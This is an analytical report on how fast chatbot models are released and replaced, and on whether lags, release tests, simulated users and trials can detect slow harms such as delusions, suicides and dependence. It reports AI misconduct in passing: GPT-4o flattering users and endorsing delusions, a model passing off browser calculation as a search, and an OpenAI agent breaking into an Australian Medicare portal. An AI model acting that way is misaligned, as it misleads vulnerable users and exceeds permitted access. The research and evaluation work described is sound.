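| *GPT-5*, Aug 7, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Aug 5, 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Feb 19, 2026 |
| GPT-5.1, Nov 12, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 24, 2025 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 19, 2026 |
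| GPT-5.2, Dec 11, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 5, 2026 | *Gemini 4 Argon*, Oct 13, 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, Mar 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Apr 16, 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 23, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, May 28, 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Jul 9, 2026 | *Claude Fable 5*, Jun 9, 2026 | |
| *GPT-6 Astra*, Sep 3, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, Sep 1, 2026 | |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Nov 17, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, Nov 9, 2026 | |
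| Median interval: 75 days | Median interval: 73 days | Median interval: 120 days |

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore typically released a new top model every ten or eleven weeks, a little less than the three months assumed earlier. New generations arrive about once a year. GPT-6 followed GPT-5 after 13 months, Claude 5 followed Claude 4 after just over 12, and Gemini 4 followed Gemini 3 after 11.

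Google's median is the least certain. Google often offers a model as a preview first, and Google Cloud dates the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to June 17, 2025, twelve weeks after people could first try it, though using that date doesn't change the median. The table also omits Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash because Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives the date each card was published or last updated, which isn't always the model's release date. If all three came out between May 19 and September 2, 2026, including them would lower Google's median to between six weeks and three months.

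The pace is much faster if cheaper models are counted. OpenAI released general-purpose models on five days between September 3 and November 17, 2026. Anthropic also did so on five days, between September 1 and November 9, according to endoflife.date.

OpenAI now also removes old models from ChatGPT sooner. GPT-4o was available for 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026. GPT-5 lasted about six months and GPT-5.1 about four. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, shows that GPT-5.5 also lasted less than six months. GPT-4.5 and o3 stayed available for 16 months, but by the end only paying users could find them, in a settings menu. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1, it automatically moved existing conversations to newer models, so one long conversation may contain replies from several versions.

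The trial periods before general release are too short to reveal a slow harm. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on June 26, and the full release came 13 days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI delayed the launch of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests because the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then gave access to a limited set of organisations and promised the model to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days".

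### Changes without a new name

A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI logged six updates to GPT-4o's behaviour between August 2024 and April 2025, and reversed the last one. In its note on the first update, OpenAI jokingly described the changes as "bug fixes and performance improvements". It explained that users tended to prefer the new version, but that it was still working out how to measure and describe such differences in detail.

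Descriptions of model updates can still lack detail. Software developers can use the label "chat-latest" to access the model ChatGPT currently uses. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI changed the model behind this label in June, August and October 2026, but it did not explain in any of the three entries what was different.

OpenAI logged some changes only after the fact. On January 10, 2026, it reduced how long GPT-5.2 spent thinking before it answered, and accidentally reduced the "Extended" setting as well. The first log entry about this is dated February 4, when OpenAI corrected the mistake. The wrong setting had been in place for 25 days, though anyone could have detected it by timing the model's answers.

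Any of these updates could start a slow harm, so the releases in the table are a minimum count of the possible starting points. Outsiders can't count changes that a company never announces.

### Dates for five harms

The next table gives the dates for four harms from chatbots and, for contrast, one acute failure. The last column counts OpenAI's main releases between the release in the second column and the company's acknowledgement. The count includes o1, a reasoning model released in late 2024, too early to appear in the first table.

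| Harm | Release | First known case | Public report | Developer's acknowledgement | Fix | Main releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery after a GPT-4o update | Apr 25, 2025 | Within two days | Apr 26–27, 2025 | Apr 27, 2025 | Reversal by Apr 29, 2025 | 0 |
| Suicides linked to Character.AI | Sep 2022 | Nov 2023 | Oct 2024 | Oct 2024 | Ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, Nov 2025 | Does not apply |
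| Suicides linked to ChatGPT | May 13, 2024 (GPT-4o) | Apr 2025 or earlier | Aug 2025 | Aug 26, 2025 | Partial, from Sep 2025 | 4 |
| Delusions linked to ChatGPT | May 13, 2024 (GPT-4o) | Unclear | May 2025 | Aug 4, 2025 | Partial, from Oct 2025 | 3 |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Jun 2026 | Autumn 2026 | Sep 2026 | Unknown | 1 or 2 |

### The flattering update

OpenAI said its April 2025 update made GPT-4o "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Over the following weekend, users posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. On April 27 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and by April 29 the company had restored the earlier version. Four days passed between the announcement and the rollback, and no new model came out in that time.

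OpenAI fixed other abrupt faults about as quickly. In June 2025 it withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. In September 2026 the company took three days to fix a bug that made two GPT-6 models worse at understanding images.

The flattery was easy to notice because it arrived suddenly, and millions of people could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. Users would have had no such comparison if the model had always flattered them a little. Altman referred to "the last couple" of updates, so the problem may have begun with the March 27 update, in which case people took a month to recognise it rather than two days.

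On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language", according to Releasebot. The update applied to the free and cheapest plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. By then OpenAI had released seven main models since the reversal. Flattery in GPT-6 may well have been much milder than in the version OpenAI withdrew after four days, but OpenAI was still working to reduce it eighteen months later.

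### Suicides linked to Character.AI and ChatGPT

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after about ten months of using Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. The public learned of the case eight months later, in October, when his mother sued the company. The company announced new protections for minors at the same time. A year later it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and the ban took full effect on November 25, 2025, thirteen months after the lawsuit.

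The Florida boy's death was the first to become widely known, but it wasn't the earliest. In September 2025 a Colorado family sued over the death of a 13-year-old girl in November 2023. The "first known case" in the table is only the earliest that anyone has come forward about, and its date may move back again.

The best-known case involving ChatGPT is that of a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, about seven months after he began using it. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. The company conceded in a post that day that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. It introduced parental controls in September, and on October 3 it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress.

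The allegations in these lawsuits don't prove that a chatbot caused a death. OpenAI disputes responsibility in the California case. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so no court decided what caused those deaths.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem more than fifteen months after it released GPT-4o. Four newer main models came out in that time, but GPT-4o was still ChatGPT's default for nearly all of it, so a fix made a few weeks earlier would have reached the model most people were using. At OpenAI's current median interval between releases, the same lag would cover six releases, and OpenAI might have removed the original model from ChatGPT long before the lag ended.

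Protections for teenagers have taken longer still. OpenAI added principles for under-18s to its rules for model behaviour in December 2025. It first published dedicated under-18 safety tests in August 2026, a year after the lawsuit, and had released five main models in between. Its *Safety* page lists further protections for teenagers in October 2026. OpenAI knew about the problem throughout, so detecting it faster would not have shortened the wait.

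News coverage can't fill the gaps in these dates. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) collected 71 articles about 36 cases. It searched from November 2022 onwards, but every included article appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. The review has nothing from October 2024, when the Florida lawsuit was in the news, probably because it screened only the first 100 Google News results for each search and the results favour recent stories.

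The coverage also concentrates on deaths. Of the 61 entries for which Chung and colleagues had full details on severity, 35 concerned a suicide. There are more entries than cases, so several must describe the same death. Only one entry cited police or medical records, while 34 relied on chat logs or screenshots.

### Delusions linked to chatbots

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, suggested in a journal editorial in August 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. The harm from leaded petrol was also predicted early. Nearly two years after the editorial, in May 2025, *Rolling Stone* reported on people who believed that ChatGPT had revealed spiritual truths to them, and other outlets soon published similar stories. On August 4 OpenAI acknowledged cases in which GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and three days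 later it launched GPT-5.

Doctors have since described some cases in detail. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) summarises a report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, either of which could have contributed. The paper also describes a review of Danish psychiatric records, which Østergaard co-wrote. The review found 38 patients whose notes mentioned harm from chatbots, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

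OpenAI's October 3 update covered signs of emotional distress in general. On October 27 the company extended its rules for model behaviour to delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) mentions early independent analyses suggesting that risks remained after the October changes.

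The length of the lag depends mostly on the starting point. The press reports came two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, a year after GPT-4o's, and less than two weeks after the flattering update. The first figure is the right one if chatbots in general can feed delusions, but if the update was to blame, people noticed almost at once. The dates alone can't establish which explanation is correct, and whether investigators can blame a particular version is a separate problem. Counting from GPT-4o gives three main releases before OpenAI's acknowledgement, but that starting point is a convention.

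### A breach that nobody had to wait for

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The magazine *Information Age* reported that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach was complete as soon as it happened, so the three-month delay came from disclosure rather than latency. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in that time, and also GPT-6 Astra if the government learned of the breach after September 3. An acute failure can therefore stay hidden from the people affected for longer than a typical release interval. Stricter disclosure rules could remove most of such a delay.

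### What 185 personal accounts add

The largest collection of detailed accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that people submitted through a form on the group's website between August 7, 2025 and February 2, 2026. The group's chief executive co-wrote the paper, but the researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis independently.

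They began with 237 responses and discarded those that were empty, were duplicates or lacked enough detail. That left 185, of which 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners or friends. The median age was 35, and 68% of the accounts involved ChatGPT. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each account and judged that 102 people (55%) had delusions. In 50 of those cases, the account described the chatbot endorsing the beliefs. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious.

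Many of the consequences were severe. Of the 185 accounts, 105 described social isolation, 61 a relationship breakdown, 39 a hospital admission and 31 a job loss. Four of the second-hand accounts reported a suicide. The accounts described only eight people as recovered, though the form didn't systematically collect information about recovery.

Only 64 accounts included the length of chatbot use. The median was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from five to 24 months. At OpenAI's median interval between main releases, about five come out in 12 months and nearly ten in 24. In the 86 accounts that dated the start of the harm, it mostly began in the second or third quarter of 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering update and let ChatGPT remember past conversations, but say the cluster of start dates may simply reflect growing use.

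Other explanations for the cluster are just as plausible. Newspapers began covering chatbot delusions in May, so people whose trouble started around then were more likely to connect it with AI. The form opened in August, and recent events are easier to remember and date. People harmed in 2023 may have blamed something else and never looked for a support group.

The study can't show how common these harms are, because the people who filled in the form were looking for somewhere to report harm. Nobody knows how many other users had similar experiences and didn't report them, or had none. Diel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, more than a million people, show signs of severe mental distress. Unlike the 185 accounts, this estimate gives a share of users, but it counts people in distress whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it.

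The study also can't establish causation. It has no comparison group, and many of the participants already had mental health problems. The paper reports that 32% had a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people reporting on themselves, the share was 55%. Some participants may have turned to a chatbot because they were already becoming ill. The raters agreed only moderately about who had delusions, because the accounts were brief and the researchers couldn't contact anyone to check.

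The 12-month figure measures how long people had used a chatbot. It is not the latency, because some of them probably kept using the chatbot after the trouble began. Subtracting the median symptom duration of four months would not give the latency either, because the two figures come from largely different people. Of the 64 people who gave a length of use, 59 were describing themselves, while 67 of the 84 accounts that gave a length of symptoms came from someone else.

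The person affected also often struggles to tell when the harm began. Relatives and friends described a loss of insight in 60% of their accounts, compared with 22% of first-hand accounts. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people experiencing a delusion may not recognise it, although the relatives may also have been describing worse cases. Either way, people can notice a harm well after it began.

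### Why the measured lags are too short

A survey taken early in a technology's life mostly finds harms that appear quickly. To see how large this effect can be, suppose people start using a product at a steady rate for three years, and all of them are eventually harmed. The delays before harm appears are spread evenly between zero and 60 months, so the true average is 30 months. At the end of the third year, a researcher finds everyone whose harm is visible and asks how long it took to appear.

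A harm with a latency of ℓ months can be visible only in people who started at least ℓ months ago. These make up (36 − ℓ)/36 of all users. Nearly everyone who will be harmed within a month or two is in the sample, almost nobody with a latency of 35 months is, and nobody at all with a longer one. Averaging over the visible cases gives

36/3 = 12 months

The researcher would report an average latency of one year instead of the true two and a half, even after finding every visible case and dating each one correctly. Seven in ten of the harms would still be to come. If the number of new users were growing, the estimate would be even lower, because a larger share of users would have started recently.

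ChatGPT had been public for just over three years when the Human Line Project's form closed. The example and the study both give 12 months by coincidence, and the study measured something different. But the example shows that a 12-month median from such a survey is compatible with much longer latencies.

The same problem affects whole categories of harm, because the table of dates includes only harms that somebody has recognised. The harms with the longest lags are therefore missing, as they were from Onakpoya and colleagues' sample of withdrawn drugs. An average lag calculated from the table's five rows would mostly describe chatbot harms that lead to screenshots, lawsuits or hospital admissions.

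The table has no row for emotional dependence, although researchers have written far more about it than about delusions. Of the 119 papers that Diel and colleagues reviewed, 36 dealt mainly with dependence and seven with psychosis. Another 15 covered people relying on chatbots to think for them, which some studies associate with worse academic performance. Neither problem has an obvious first case or a date when everyone agreed it was real. Researchers have found that dependence on chatbots correlates with symptoms of poor mental health, but the correlation doesn't show which came first.

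Statisticians can often correct for waits that haven't finished. If a patient in a study is still well after four years, statisticians record the wait as "at least four years" and include it in the estimate. They can do this because they know who the patients are. If ChatGPT has been causing a harm unnoticed since November 2022, the lag is already four years, but nobody can add it to the data without knowing that the harm exists.

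Slow harms from the newest models have had even less time to appear. On December 5, 2026, GPT-6 Astra had been public for 93 days. In the Human Line Project's accounts, half of the people who gave a length of use had used chatbots for about a year or more, and nobody could yet have used GPT-6 for that long. The absence of reports of slow harm specific to GPT-6 is therefore to be expected whether or not the model causes any.

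To estimate latency properly, researchers would have to follow all participants from their first use of a chatbot, including those who never come to harm. Morrin and colleagues call for prospective studies of this kind that record how the harms relate to model releases and updates.

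## Can tests before release find harms that need long exposure?

Following users from their first conversation takes at least as long as the harm takes to appear, so a developer would much rather find slow harms before release. Testing before release often works for acute harms, which show in a single reply. But most release tests don't involve a person, so they can't show a cumulative-exposure harm developing.

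### What a release test observes

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, sort emotional harms from AI into single-turn, multi-turn and long-term. The first two are much like acute and cumulative-exposure harms. Long-term harm changes what a person feels and expects from other people, perhaps without the person knowing. Ifländer and colleagues argue that these harms differ in kind as well as in length, and that current safety tests mostly catch single-turn harms. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but it suggests a difficulty with relying on longer tests. Even a very long test conversation gives the tester only a transcript, which may not show how the person has changed.

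Few tests are long. Morrin and colleagues describe mental-health benchmarks that mostly grade a single reply, and newer ones that tend to stop after five turns. (A turn is one message or one exchange, depending on the study.) One of the longer academic tests, from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), has 12 turns. The simulated user forms early delusions in turns 4 to 6, and they harden in turns 7 to 9.

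In October 2025 OpenAI published results from test conversations of up to 40 turns about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation grew, while the October version was more consistent. A test of single replies would have missed that difference. In December 2025 Anthropic published results from similar tests, apparently of about 15 turns, but gave only overall scores. Both companies graded the model's replies and did not measure effects on people. The tests were also much shorter than some real use. The California teenager whose parents sued OpenAI had sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health.

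### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tests unreleased models on real conversations instead of invented ones. Williams and colleagues pick random points in recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after the user's latest message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about having used a tool. The team uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and later checks the forecast against real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

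The forecasts are fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies might get a forecast of 15. Some errors are about ten times larger. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Those figures cover only forbidden content, and across every kind of misbehaviour the simulation was right 84% of the time.

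The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its advantage was mainly in the categories that did change, where it came closer in 8 of 11.

Two other results are encouraging. Models seldom identify the simulation as a test. When GPT-5.2 had to classify conversations as real or tests, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all conventional tests. The method would also have caught a fault nobody had been looking for, GPT-5.1's tendency to use a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

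These tests examine only the new model's next reply. The user wrote their messages to the old model, and those messages stay the same whatever the new model writes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss how users and models adapt to each other.

Suppose the old and new models both ask the user to stay in one reply out of 100. People like the new model more and send it 60 messages a day instead of 20. The simulation correctly forecasts a rate of 1%, but the typical user's exposure triples, from one such request every five days to three.

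Williams and colleagues have some evidence that users' messages change little between versions. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had started with GPT-5.2 and others started with GPT-5.4 itself. Misbehaviour rates never differed between the two sets by more than a factor of about 2.5, and most of the large forecasting errors had other causes. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5 and the data end that month, so its users had known the model for less than four weeks.

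OpenAI also tried simulating several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in its forecasts. Those forecasts were of how often the model writes a bad reply, so the result is weak evidence about how people change. The method could still help with slow harms, because a developer can have the grader count any behaviour. For example, the grader could count the model's appeals for users to stay or its claims of emotion before release, and the developer could compare the counts with the previous model's. The developer would still need to find out whether these leading indicators predict harm, as it would when monitoring after release.

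*DelusionEval* (2026), the collection of real chats on which Akpinar and colleagues tried their detector, works in much the same way. The tested model sees up to twenty messages from a chat with a user who showed signs of delusion, and writes the next reply. The evaluation discards that reply, and the next test continues from what the original chatbot said. According to Stanford's project page, every model tested wrote fewer delusional and sycophantic replies than the original chatbots, but all still wrote some.

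A fixed conversation history can make a new model look more or less harmful than it would be in use. The new model might have calmed the user at the third message, but at the fourth it still has to respond to someone the old chatbot has encouraged. If the new model is more seductive than the old one, the test misses the effect its own earlier messages would have had on the user.

### Simulating a user who gets worse

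Researchers can simulate users by writing the user's side of the conversation themselves. Software can then run months' worth of conversation in a few hours, which is the method's main appeal to anyone worried about the pace of releases.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, examined how a long conversation history changes a model's replies. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. Lee comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, and the chatbot takes a name, claims to be conscious and helps him collect evidence. The team then gave five models the same 12 test messages, in which Lee proposes, for example, to stop his psychiatric medication or cut off his family. Each model answered with no history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. Raters who didn't know which model wrote a reply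 scored its risk from 0 to 3.

GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 and then 2.12 as the history grew. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, while Grok 4.1 Fast was already at 1.65 with no history. But Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant averaged 0.26 and 0.12, and intervened more with longer histories, which they treated as evidence that something was wrong with Lee. A short test would therefore have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and missed some strengths of the two safer models.

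The study is small, with one fictional user and 200 replies, mostly one for each combination of model, message and history. But the team collected every reply in a single day, and it tested the original version of GPT-4o, from May 2024. OpenAI could in principle have found this weakness before releasing the model, more than a year before it acknowledged the problem.

In practice, somebody would have had to know what to test for. Nicholls and colleagues based Lee on published cases and on talks with psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. By May 2024, an editorial had predicted such cases, but there were hardly any to base a simulation on. A simulation like this is good at checking whether a new model repeats a known slow harm, but it is much less likely to reveal one that nobody has described.

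Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless user who progresses from odd experiences to psychosis. Four trained raters judged when each model began to treat the messages as signs of illness. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, never did.

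Recognising the problem and acting on it were separate abilities. GPT-5.1 Instant consistently treated the user as unwell from day 21, but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a break on 28 of the 30 days, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature rather than a success. A real user might have taken the advice on day 3, or might have switched to a more agreeable chatbot. The test can't show which, because its scripted user gets worse on schedule whatever the model says.

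The largest simulation has the same limitation. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, started from 18 reported cases of addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, and ran each one with four models, for 157,054 turns in total. A language model judged that 37% of the replies it classified would make harm more likely. It judged each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, even though the study was about escalation. Nobody has checked its judgments against what happens to real people.

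Letting the simulated user react would fix the rigid script. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), GPT-5 plays the user, working from examples of a real Reddit user's writing and the chatbot's latest message, and replies in one to three sentences. This lets the conversation go differently with different chatbots. But the instructions tell GPT-5 to copy the person's style, which doesn't guarantee that the beliefs it expresses will shift as that person's would. It also can't lose sleep or stop calling friends. Before trusting a simulated user, researchers would need data from real people to show that it changes over several months as they do.

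### Trials with people

Several teams have randomly assigned people to different chatbots and measured the effects. The shortest experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). They involved 2,405 people, 800 of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using a companion chatbot with three weeks of playing word games.

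Two trials lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which assigned people to text or voice versions of GPT-4o and to different kinds of topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to vary how strongly its replies encouraged friendship with the user, across five levels.

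| Trial | People and duration | Main effects | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | 800 people, one conversation | With the sycophantic chatbot, people felt 25% more "in the right" and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship | In a separate experiment, a warm or a neutral style made no difference to either |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Satisfaction with real social contact was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 with a neutral one (0.20 standard deviations) | Time spent with others, intellectual humility |
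| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Three weeks, at least 10 minutes a day | Chatbot users had more desire to connect socially (1.95 against 1.46 after a week) | Loneliness, social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Allowing for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely (coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04) and less dependent (−0.07 and −0.11) than text users | An engaging voice had no significant effect on socialising |
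| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Friendlier chatbots raised sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100, and the wish for future AI companionship by nearly 6 | Emotional health (0.00 standard deviations), social health (0.04) |

Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation is enough to change what people say about a quarrel, so a developer could look for such effects in the last days before a launch. They measured the change straight away, so they can't say whether it lasts. Whether an effect appears may also depend on what is measured. In an experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation didn't make people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less.

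The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence that a short test with people can mislead. In the first session, people rated the friendly chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew, and grew faster with the friendly chatbots. A developer who chose a model by its first-session ratings would pick a friendly one and miss both the decline in its appeal and people's growing attachment to it.

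Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single conversation with an AI and questioned them again a month later. The AI's friendliness had no significant effect on how much these people wanted AI companionship, but it did have one on people who had conversations for a month. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so comparing the studies gives weaker evidence than comparing groups within each one.

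The null results deserve as much weight as the effects. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the average person's emotional health was about the same after a month with a friendly chatbot as after a month with a cold one. This counts against the view that chatbots quickly damage most users.

All five trials could still miss a slow harm, partly because participants had little exposure. Fang and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the whole trial. Kirk and colleagues' participants had 21 sessions of 5 to 10 minutes, or at most three and a half hours in total. In the 185 accounts of chatbot harm discussed earlier, the median length of use was a year.

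Besides average effects, Kirk and colleagues looked for individuals who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern that resembles early addiction. They estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one. The pattern is a warning sign rather than an illness, and the statistical evidence for the difference is modest.

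Severe harms are too rare for trials of this size to detect. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Among 2,028 people, that would be one or two. If a new model doubled the share to 0.14%, a trial would need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Heavy users might show harm sooner, but the evidence for this is only correlational. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But they chose how much to use it, so something else in their lives may have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed chatbot users at two points in time, found that sustained companionship with AI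 predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The same explanation could apply there. Fang and colleagues also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so they can't tell whether the small average fall in loneliness over the four weeks came from ChatGPT or from the time of year.

An experimenter can't ethically require someone to spend three hours a day with a chatbot for a year. It would be easier to defend recruiting people who already use one that much and giving a random half of them a daily limit.

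### A six-month trial ends two releases late

Longer trials would answer some of these objections, but they would outlast the gap between model releases. Suppose a developer replaces its models every three months and starts a six-month trial on the day it releases one. The first successor arrives halfway through the trial, and the second as it ends. At OpenAI's recent median of 75 days between releases, a third arrives about six weeks after the trial ends, quite possibly before anyone has finished analysing the data. If a harm takes eighteen months to appear, the developer would release six more models before the end of a trial long enough to detect it, or seven at OpenAI's pace.

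Even a four-week trial can take too long to keep up with changes to the model. Fang and colleagues dated their paper March 25, 2025. OpenAI updated GPT-4o two days later and released the flattering version a month after the paper, so the trial couldn't have included either update.

The developer could finish the trial before releasing the model, but it would have to hold each model back for six months, which amounts to a slower rollout. Or it could start a new six-month trial with every release. Two trials would always be under way, and every three months one would produce a result about a model two releases old. That is tolerable if the old model's effects on people resemble the new one's.

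### Do the results carry over?

Defenders of frequent releases can reply that the results of a trial on an old model still apply to any newer model that shares the harmful behaviour, such as flattery or excessive friendliness.

Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests how developers could predict attachment before release. The researchers had a language model rate the friendliness of 100 models from 1 to 10, and the ratings rose by about one point a year between 2023 and 2025. They then matched those ratings to the friendliness settings in their trial, where 0 is Llama's normal behaviour and 1 is the friendliest version. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to 0.28, and attachment peaked at around 0.5. A developer could rate an unreleased model in an afternoon and use the trial's results to estimate the expected attachment, without waiting a month for a new trial.

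That shortcut depends on two assumptions. The first is about the model's behaviour, which the developer has to measure again in each new model because it can change abruptly. In Sterna and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised that the user was ill, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on day 6. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 responded to the same long history in opposite ways. A trial of either older model would have exaggerated the danger of its successor. This assumption is easy to check because it concerns only what the model writes.

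The other assumption is that a given amount of friendliness affects people in the same way even when the rest of the model changes. A friendly model that is also more capable, or available by voice all day, may affect people more than Llama 3.1 did in ten-minute text chats. Kirk and colleagues tested another feature that might also matter, memory of earlier conversations. It had no effect on emotional or social health in their trial, though a month may be too short to see one.

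A trial could test this directly with four groups of users. Two would use the old model, one in a friendly version and one in a reserved version, and two would use the new model in the same versions, matched for friendliness. Before the trial, the developer would publish a prediction for the new model based on the old one, much as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. If friendliness raises dependence by 6 points with the old model and by about 6 with the new, the old results apply to the new model. If it raises dependence by 12 points with the new model, something else in that model is adding to the effect, and the developer needs fresh trials.

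Such a trial has to be large, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single effect of the same size. The developer could repeat it once per model generation instead of at every release, but the old model would have to stay available to the participants until the trial ended. A six-month trial would last longer than OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 in ChatGPT.

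## Can a slow harm be traced to a model that has been replaced?

Suppose someone falls ill after a year of talking to a chatbot whose developer has replaced the model several times. Did the chatbot contribute to the illness? If so, which version or feature was responsible? Does the current model have the same effect?

To find out whether chatbots cause a harm, researchers have to compare people who used them with similar people who didn't. To attribute the harm to one version or feature, they have to compare its users with users whose chatbot differed only in that respect. A developer can partly find out whether today's model causes the same harm by testing it, without any records of past use. So if someone knows what to test for, current users can get some protection even if nobody traces the old harm to its source.

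### One person, four versions

Take an invented user, Anna, whose chatbot gets a new model every three months.

| Months | Model | Average daily use | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | A | 20 minutes | Nothing |
| 4–6 | B | 30 minutes | The developer adds memory in month 5 |
| 7–9 | C | 2 hours | Anna loses her job in month 7 |
| 10–12 | D | 3 hours | She sleeps badly and stops seeing friends |

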